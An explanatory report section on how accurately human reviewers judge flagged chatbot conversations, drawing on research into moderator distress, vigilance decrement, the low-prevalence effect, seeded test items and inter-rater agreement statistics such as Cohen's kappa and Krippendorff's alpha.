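Direct studies are small. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 US moderators reported spending an average of 4.68 hours a day on potentially distressing images, and 17 of them had reviewed material showing child abuse. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, and about four in ten worked directly for a major technology company. Their pay and conditions were very different from the Indian moderators', so findings from one group may not hold for the other.

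Evidence on turnover is weaker still. The YouTube lawsuit, as quoted by Edwards (2022), alleges that many moderators stay for less than a year because of low wages, short contracts and trauma, and that the company was chronically understaffed. If every moderator stayed exactly one year and new ones arrived steadily, a quarter of the team would always have less than three months' experience. That could lower accuracy where the rules take more than three months to learn.

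None of these studies tested whether distressed moderators make more mistakes. They plausibly do, but it is hard to guess which kind. A hypervigilant reviewer might see danger in harmless cases, while an exhausted or apathetic one might dismiss dangerous ones. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same moderators over time, recording their symptoms and checking their decisions against known answers.

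### Experiments with blurred images

Experiments with blurred images have measured both accuracy and emotional impact, but they tested how an interface affects reviewers, not how distress affects their judgement. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked online crowd workers to sort images into sexual, graphic and safe categories. Each worker judged nine images through one of six interfaces. One interface showed the images unblurred, and two applied a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. The other three started with a strong blur that workers could reduce with a slider, clear in small patches by clicking, or lift temporarily from a small area by moving the mouse over it.

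Permanent blur lowered the workers' accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at the medium level and 26.9 points at the strong level, compared with ordinary images. With the removable blurs, neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly from the ordinary condition. The mouse-over version also seemed easiest on the workers. Of those who used it, 18% agreed that the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw ordinary images. Clicking to reveal the image appeared to make the work more draining, with 51% agreeing, possibly because revealing an image patch by patch was tiring.

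These workers spent about 14 minutes on the task and were predicting how a full-time job would feel. They also saw fairly clear examples and used their own judgement rather than a platform's rulebook. Professional moderators may react differently. Das and colleagues describe an earlier test at Google, in which Karunakaran and Ramakrishan studied real moderators working through their actual review queues. Moderators felt better viewing images in black and white, and they still caught the most violent ones. Blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over the image. This raises doubts about the design that Das and colleagues recommend, although theirs uncovered only a small area at a time.

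Text is closer to what most chatbot reviewers read. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested an interface that hid the targets of hateful comments or paraphrased the offensive parts. The changes made no significant difference to average accuracy, which was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, but the groups that saw paraphrases or could reveal the original wording took longer. All the groups fell well short of the 95% that employers demand, which suggests either that hate speech is hard to judge or that the researchers' answer key was stricter than a typical assessor.

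### From public posts to private conversations

IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) points out that AI companies and social media platforms use similar outsourced workers to label and filter content. AI companies could easily adopt the same quotas too. But conversations can take far longer to read than posts, so reviewers with a social media quota would have to judge them from excerpts and would lose context, as the moderators in India did. If an AI company gives its reviewers several minutes per case, their error rate could be lower than a social media moderator's because they would have more evidence. They would also have more text to read, however, and could overlook the one message that matters.

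Privacy makes some moderation mistakes harder to discover. Other people can see a social media post and complain if a moderator wrongly leaves it up, and 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe were complaints of this kind. When a platform didn't supply such a post, the centre could sometimes open it through a link from the person who complained. Usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, and a user who has got away with misuse won't report it. Appeals at an AI company therefore reveal some wrongful bans but almost no missed misuse. Even the bans may be hard for outsiders to check. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended social media accounts, the centre had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150.

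A chatbot reviewer also has to work out what the user intends. Many social media rules concern the post itself, such as a threat or a nude image, so a moderator can compare the post with the rule. But a novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner may all use the same words to ask a chatbot how a poison works. An assessor who rereads the conversation can check only whether they make the same guess about intent as the reviewer. To find out whether the guess was right, they would need to know what the user did next, and Spence and colleagues note that moderators often hear nothing more even about cases they escalate to the authorities.

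## How attention fails over time and when misuse is rare

Reviewers would make mistakes even if their rules were clear and their quotas reasonable. Psychologists have found that people who watch for something tend to detect less of it as time passes, and that they miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Both findings could matter for reviewers, who work long shifts and spend most of them reading harmless cases.

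The decline in attention over time became a practical problem during the Second World War, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024). Radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on duty and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour, so he recommended limiting shifts to that length.

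Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it, beginning with the experiments Mackworth published from 1948. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Just telling tired reviewers to concentrate may therefore achieve very little.

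### Worse judgement or more caution

A reviewer who catches less misuse late in a shift may have become worse at recognising it or more reluctant to report it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two. Signal detection theory separates them by also using the false-alarm rate. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of misuse. Real misuse gives more on average than harmless cases do, but the amounts overlap, and the reviewer reports a case when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

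With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, the two measures are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between misuse and harmless cases in the reviewer's judgement, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, measures the reviewer's caution about reporting cases. When *c* is 0, the share of misuse they miss equals the share of harmless cases they wrongly report. When *c* is positive, they lean towards dismissing cases.

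Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 90% to 80% during a shift:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if only caution has changed | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Later, if the cases have become harder to tell apart | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

In the last row, *c* rises even though the reviewer demands as much evidence as before. This happens because *c* measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint moves when the groups come closer together.

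In the hypothetical queue of about a million flags a day, 9,000 of them real, reviewers would miss 900 more real cases a day after either change. The more cautious reviewers would also wrongly report about 57,000 fewer harmless messages, while the less able ones would wrongly report as many as before. The company could reverse the extra caution by telling reviewers to report more doubtful cases, but this would not restore the lost ability.

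### What declines during a long watch

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. According to Klein and Feltmate, Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence in the 1970s and found consistent evidence that observers grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell less often, and when it did, *d′* dropped by about 20%.

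Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity declines only when items arrive at least once every 2.5 seconds and observers have to compare each one with a standard they hold in memory. A moderator who judges posts against remembered rules meets the second criterion, but even one with 15 seconds per post works far too slowly to meet the first. In 1995, however, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority, including some with slower tasks.

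Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses could be an illusion. Observers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, and someone who makes none at the start can't make fewer later. If they become more cautious, only their hit rate can fall, and the formula gives a lower *d′* even if their judgement hasn't worsened.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words that named four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included names of animals without four legs, which are easier to report by mistake than names of ordinary objects. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers counted all the other words together. But when they compared the four-legged animals only with the other animals, they found that people had become more cautious without losing sensitivity.

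Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research. They accept that scarce false alarms and periods of complete inattention can each make an observer appear to lose sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that real losses never happen.

There are also several rival explanations for the decline in performance. One is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Another is that the task demands too little, so people become bored and their minds wander. People may also begin a watch expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate think each of these explanations is partly right and that several processes often operate at once.

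The remedy depends on why attention fails. Rest should help a reviewer whose mental resources are depleted, while a bored reviewer may need more varied work, and one who has stopped expecting misuse may need to see it more often.

*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) tested how the frequency of targets affects detection. Participants watched dots approach a central object and pressed a button if a dot failed to turn away at the expected point. These targets made up half of the relevant dots in one condition and 6% in the other. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, in blocks of 110 seconds. The miss rate fell from 29% in the first block to about 17% when targets were frequent, but rose from 40% to 76% when they were rare.

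The 76% is a rough figure because each block in the rare condition contained only two targets, so a participant could miss only none, half or all of them. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues advise caution about any single block. The difference between the conditions is more reliable, since it was clear from the fourth block onwards. Participants spent the same time on both tasks, so time alone can't explain why they got worse at one and better at the other. The result fits boredom or falling expectations well, but it fits exhaustion only if waiting for a rare event is more tiring than responding to frequent ones, as supporters of that account believe.

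### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity also increases misses when people check separate pictures for a target. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

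Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, replicated it with students who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The students were told after each answer whether it was right. Without a camera watching them, they produced these results:

| Displays containing a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
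| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The students could distinguish tools from other objects almost as well when tools were rare, but they became far more reluctant to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, caution about reporting them rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but the ability to distinguish them from other items did not change reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

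A leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that rarity makes them demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. A reviewer who expects no misuse could therefore stop reading a long chatbot conversation before reaching the message that shows it.

Reviewers could miss rare misuse even when they are alert. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, asked people to watch 35 colour-changing discs for 15 minutes and respond whenever one turned a particular green. Participants missed a larger share of targets when there were 10 in a session than when there were 60. In a later experiment, the researchers also measured alertness by having participants detect flashes, and found it was no lower when targets were rare.

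Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

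*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained airport security officers show the effect too, but how much it contributes to failures at real checkpoints is less clear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Without a comparison in which the same items appeared often, we can't tell how much of that failure was due to rarity rather than poor equipment, good concealment or haste.

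The effect also applies to each type of target separately. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees fraud could become good at spotting it while missing the occasional plan for an attack.

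### When rarity makes people stricter about behaviour

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, students began to call some purple dots blue. In another experiment, threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, and students began to judge neutral faces as threats. The effect with the dots persisted even when the researchers tried warning students about the change, telling them to be consistent and paying them to do so.

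Another of their experiments is closer to content review, because the participants judged text and could take as long as they liked. The researchers asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Some were clearly unethical and others ambiguous, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to about 4%. Those students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

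Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated why rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target in some tasks and more willing in others. Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the difference to feedback. When people learn after each decision that another item was harmless, they come to expect harmless items and demand more evidence. Without feedback, a long run of negative answers may make them doubt their idea of the target, and they start to include borderline examples. In visual searches, though, removing feedback usually weakens the extra caution without reversing it.

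Chatbot reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, and many of their cases are ambiguous, as the research proposals were. But reading a long conversation to find one dangerous message is more like a visual search. The same reviewer could plausibly miss a rare threat and also ban someone for a borderline remark. Such bans seem most likely when reviewers who are used to frequent misuse suddenly see little of it, for example after a company closes down a large fraud operation.

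### Reviewers who control their own pace

Mackworth's observers had to notice a brief movement, and they missed it if they looked away. A flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a moment's inattention may only delay the decision slightly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical images, which experts can examine until they choose to move on.

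Breast screening is a good test of whether this matters. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed decisions by 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, close to the 0.9% rate of real misuse in the hypothetical queue. The experts set their own pace and breaks, and they spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms.

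The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Since they found just as many cancers, the drop in recalls meant fewer false alarms. Easier cases late in a session probably don't explain this pattern, because in half of the trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on.

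A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women had a slightly worse result. Over the first 100 cases, cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%) and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about whom they recalled, but with different consequences. If the English readers began by recalling women with even minimal signs, they could become stricter without missing more cancers. Similarly, if chatbot reviewers became stricter about what they reported, this would do little harm if they started by reporting almost anything doubtful, but more if they already dismissed borderline cases.

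These results weaken the case for applying Mackworth's 30-minute limit to content review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that only four of 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database tested it in real work. But the mammogram readers had more freedom than many moderators. A moderator with a quota of 1,500 posts can spend a minute on one only by rushing others.

One of the four studies, which followed 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, suggests that this difference matters. It found limited evidence of a decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but a clearer decline at a high rate. Skilled mammogram readers can sense that something is wrong in as little as a quarter of a second, which may be why they can speed up safely. A reviewer can't take in a long conversation that quickly, so reading faster probably means skipping some of it.

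There appears to be no comparable published study of content moderators or chatbot reviewers over a shift. The experiments with animal words and research proposals involved reading, but they didn't reproduce a day's work. An AI company could do the analysis if it recorded the time of each decision and knew the right answer for some cases.

### How flagging changes what reviewers expect

The low-prevalence effect depends on how common misuse is among the messages reviewers see, and classifiers make it far more common. In the hypothetical service, one message in 100,000 is misuse. A reviewer who read 1,500 unfiltered messages a shift would see a real case about once every 67 shifts. A reviewer who reads only flagged messages sees 13 or 14 every shift.

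Even so, real misuse makes up only 0.9% of the flags. Miyazaki's students missed a third of their targets when targets made up 2% of the items. The better classifier from the earlier example produces a tenth of the false alarms, which raises the share of real misuse to 8.3%. That is close to the 10% condition, in which the students missed 19% of their targets.

If reviewers behaved like those students, they would recognise about 6,000 of the 9,000 real cases with the first classifier and 7,300 with the second. The better classifier would help reviewers catch more misuse even though it flags no more real cases. The numbers will differ for conversations, since the students were looking at pictures of tools, but a similar improvement seems likely. Reviewers who see many false alarms may also learn to distrust the flags.

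Rarity should hardly be a problem in some queues, such as fal's, where reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags for abuse images. In a mixed queue, however, one kind of misuse can be rare even when misuse overall is not. If 8% of cases are misuse and nearly all of those are spam, a reviewer may see a planned attack only once in many thousands of cases. Putting suspected attacks in a separate queue would make them less rare for its reviewers, although cases wait longer when a small specialist team handles them.

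### Breaks and rotation

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite rules that require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. Most laboratory results support frequent breaks. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection.

The evidence from real work is less favourable. In the airport study, some screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while others chose when to stop, up to a limit of one hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, and those who could choose reported being more engaged.

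In breast screening, breaks partly reversed the fall in false alarms. Experts recalled about 4.7% of women after a break of at least 20 minutes and 5% at the start of a working day, without finding more cancers. In a programme that screens two million women a year, recalling 3.24% instead of 4.66% would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled each year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts choose when to stop. Reviewers of violent or sexual material also need breaks to recover from what they have seen, whatever the effect on accuracy.

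There is less evidence about rotation, in which people switch tasks or take cases in a different order. The breast screening data come from a trial of one such scheme. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, two experts normally read the same batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same woman. In the trial, reversing the order for one expert had no effect on cancer detection, which is what one would expect if detection doesn't decline during a session.

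Moving reviewers between kinds of case might relieve boredom, but it would also change which kinds of misuse they expect to see. Someone who has just spent an hour on obvious spam may expect more spam and be slow to recognise anything else. A company that rotates reviewers should therefore measure hit rates separately for each type of misuse.

### Feedback and seeded test items

Feedback helped Mackworth's observers stay alert, but it can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger increases in caution when participants got feedback after every decision. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. They found no such effect when feedback came only after a block of decisions, but all the data on block feedback came from a single publication.

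In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues gave participants feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, and the participants became too willing to report cancer. A company that did this to its reviewers would be deceiving them and could cause many wrongful bans. Telling reviewers about every real miss the company discovers would be more honest, but it may discover very few.

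Other remedies have done little. When Miyazaki filmed the students, misses at 2% prevalence fell only from 33.4% to 30.7%. Wolfe and colleagues tried several approaches, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

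Seeded test items, which are cases with known answers, apply the same idea throughout the working day. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people searched for letters, with test items mixed randomly among the real trials. People found more of the real targets in all four. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no significant change in false alarms. Test items helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common.

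However, when participants searched for both a T and an O but every test item contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in test items. A chatbot company that added old fraud cases to its review queue as tests might therefore improve detection only of familiar kinds of fraud. Varied examples might teach reviewers to recognise a broader category, but Becker and colleagues did not test that.

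Airports already use seeded items on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and notifies screeners immediately when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that detection increased at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is or which settings work best. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in simulated breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read every case.

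Test items also take up reviewers' time. To raise the share of misuse in the hypothetical queue from 0.9% to 10%, a company would have to replace about 138 of a reviewer's 1,500 daily cases with test items, so the reviewer would read 9% fewer real flags. If hit rates improved from 68.0% to 75.6%, as in the letter search, the gain would barely make up for the cases left unread. If they improved as much as they did between Miyazaki's 2% and 10% conditions, reviewers would catch about 10% more misuse overall. A team with spare capacity would keep the whole benefit in both cases, because it could add test items without leaving real flags unread.

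A company can also use test items to measure hit rates, which ordinary accuracy scores hide when misuse is rare. But frequent test items make reviewers expect more misuse, which changes the behaviour being measured. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding their 100 cases slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. However, adding test items this slowly makes individual scores unreliable. A reviewer who catches 80% of misuse would score between 65% and 95% on 20 test items about 19 times out of 20, so a company would need to combine results from many reviewers or wait months to judge one.

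## How often reviewers agree

A company that has few cases with known answers can give two reviewers the same cases and compare their verdicts. If they often disagree, either at least one of them is often wrong or the rules allow more than one answer. But when misuse is rare, counting how often they agree makes the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers read the same 1,000 cases. Each finds misuse in 50, but they have only 20 of those cases in common:

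| | Second reviewer: misuse | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: misuse | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 940 of the 1,000 cases, or 94%, but nearly all of these are cases both consider harmless. Each reviewer flags 50 cases as misuse, and the other flags only 20 of those, or 40%. If both had picked their 50 cases at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5% of all cases on average (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95).

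Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers exceed this chance level. With observed agreement *p*ₒ and chance agreement *p*ₑ,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

With 94% observed agreement and 90.5% expected by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers never found misuse in the same case, they would still agree on 90% of cases, but kappa would be slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same combination of high raw agreement and negative kappa.

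Researchers often describe kappas with a scale by Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha does too, but it starts from disagreement:

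α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between reviewers, can be calculated even when each reviewer has read only some of the cases. When reviewers rate severity on a scale, it can also treat a disagreement between "safe" and "very harmful" as worse than one between two neighbouring ratings.

Kappa has a serious weakness when the base rate is very low or very high. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of misuse and wrongly report 5% of harmless cases, and make their mistakes independently. Their skill is the same in every row below:

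| Base rate of misuse | Raw agreement | Kappa | Findings of misuse that the other reviewer confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 15% |

As misuse becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. The low kappa reflects a real feature of the company's queue: at a 1% base rate, most findings of misuse are false alarms, and the two reviewers raise them on different cases. But it is a poor measure of the reviewers' skill, and it can't be used to compare teams fairly when their queues have different base rates.

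In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) examined real screening decisions about 401,682 women in England. Pairs of readers agreed on 93.6% of women attending for the first time and 97.2% of returning women, whose earlier mammograms helped the readers. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.62 for both groups. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is inappropriate when the condition is rare.

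The alternatives also have problems. One that Quinn and colleagues prefer, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 when there are two possible verdicts. The two reviewers in the first example would score 0.88 on it instead of 0.37. Two reviewers who dismissed every case unread would get a perfect score, whereas kappa and alpha are undefined when everyone gives every case the same verdict. A company could avoid choosing between these measures by publishing the whole table, or at least the share of one reviewer's findings of misuse that another confirms.

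### Agreement about harmful prompts and replies

The closest public evidence comes from datasets built to train or test safety systems. People label users' prompts or AI models' replies, much as a reviewer does, but they don't decide whether to close anyone's account. Two earlier datasets are *BeaverTails* (2023), in which crowd workers checked questions and answers against 14 categories of harm, and *WildGuard* (2024), which covers prompts, replies and refusals.

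More recent studies asked people to judge different things. Two people labelled 1,050 exchanges for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026). Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, focused on prompts that were hard for a classifier to decide. Participants in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) rated replies from four AI models. Annotators for *HarmThoughts* (2026) looked for harmful steps in models' written reasoning, and those for *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) read replies to programming requests.

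| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails* | Crowd workers, about three per exchange | Safe or unsafe | 82% raw |
| | | Which of two replies is less harmful | 61% raw |
| *WildGuard* | Three annotators per exchange | Harmful prompt | Kappa 0.55 |
| | | Harmful reply | Kappa 0.50 |
| | | Whether the model refused | Kappa 0.72 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Two people | Harmful exchange | 93% raw, kappa 0.66 |
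| Ferrao and colleagues | Six university students | Harmful prompt | Kappa 0.55 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 17 participants | Harm on a five-point scale | Alpha 0.80 |
| *HarmThoughts* | Eight annotators in two groups | Type of harmful step | Kappa 0.74 and 0.80 |
| *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* | Three of the authors | Four levels of harm | Alpha 0.95 |

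Agreement seems to depend heavily on the task. WildGuard's annotators agreed more about whether a model had refused, which is usually plain from the text, than about whether its reply was harmful. BeaverTails' 82% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because slightly more than half of the exchanges were unsafe and chance alone would produce about 51%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.63 if the 82% refers to pairs of workers.

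Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that a classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. A company might send similar prompts to human reviewers when its own classifier is unsure. The students disagreed among themselves, and they gave 27.5% of the prompts a different label from the one in the original WildGuard data. Many of those prompts were adversarial, meaning that they disguised a request, for example as fiction or role-play. The students changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others.

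A single kappa can hide the pattern of disagreement. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one reviewer labeled 161 exchanges harmful and the other labeled 103. These totals and their raw agreement imply that both labeled the same 93 harmful. In 68 of their 78 disagreements, only the first reviewer saw harm. Random errors would have split more evenly, so the reviewers were using different thresholds.

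Reviewers may also seem more or less reliable depending on the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, alpha was 0.82 for replies from GPT-4o but only 0.53 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5, possibly because few of Claude's replies were harmful. A lopsided mix of harmful and harmless replies can lower alpha, just as it lowers kappa.

In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 online participants to rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Participants disagreed most about prompts designed to be moderately to fairly harmful, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. *IndicSafe* (2026) found the same tendency in agreement between people and an AI model, with a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. A team that reviews many obvious cases could therefore have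 high overall agreement and still disagree about the difficult ones.

### Experts and crowd workers

Experts can disagree even after training together. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Their agreement, measured by alpha, still ranged from only −0.20 to 0.21 across the eight qualities they rated, far below the 0.67 that researchers commonly require before drawing conclusions. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts than about replies involving attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

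The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

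Six mental health clinicians agreed much more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Three of them independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations with users at different levels of suicide risk, and alpha was 0.77. They used a form with 30 specific items. Under its scoring guide, a chatbot that fails to remind the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm, so the clinicians didn't have to decide for themselves how much the omission mattered, the question that had divided the psychiatrists.

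The detailed guide probably explains much of the difference, but the studies aren't a controlled comparison. All six clinicians worked for the company that developed the test, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, their ratings weren't unanimous about a quarter of the time. Their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. Under the scoring guide, one serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so a clinician who overlooks it can give the best rating instead. A company's rules could have the same effect if a single sentence is enough to justify a ban.

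OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's own clinical experts, rating ChatGPT's replies to users in distress, agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, no better than crowd workers achieved on a different task in BeaverTails.

Agreement was highest in the programming study, where the reviewers were the researchers themselves and had defined the labels together and chosen examples before they started. Shared, specific definitions seem to help more than professional qualifications. However, people who write their own rules also share assumptions they may never write down, so new reviewers might apply the rules less consistently.

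Some reported agreement figures also measure agreement after reviewers have discussed their verdicts. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.74 among three AI safety experts on items where all three had first given different verdicts. Because their first verdicts never matched on those items, the figure must describe their labels after discussion. It shows that the experts could settle their differences by talking, which a reviewer working through a queue alone cannot do.

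### Why reviewers disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues argue that companies need to know the cause of a disagreement because different causes need different remedies. They studied the part of *DICES Dataset* (2023) in which 123 people rated the same 350 AI conversations and safety experts supplied reference ratings. For each person, they trained a simple model to find rules that reproduced that person's ratings. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the AI changes the subject. They then looked for rules that appeared in a person's model but not in one trained on the experts' ratings.

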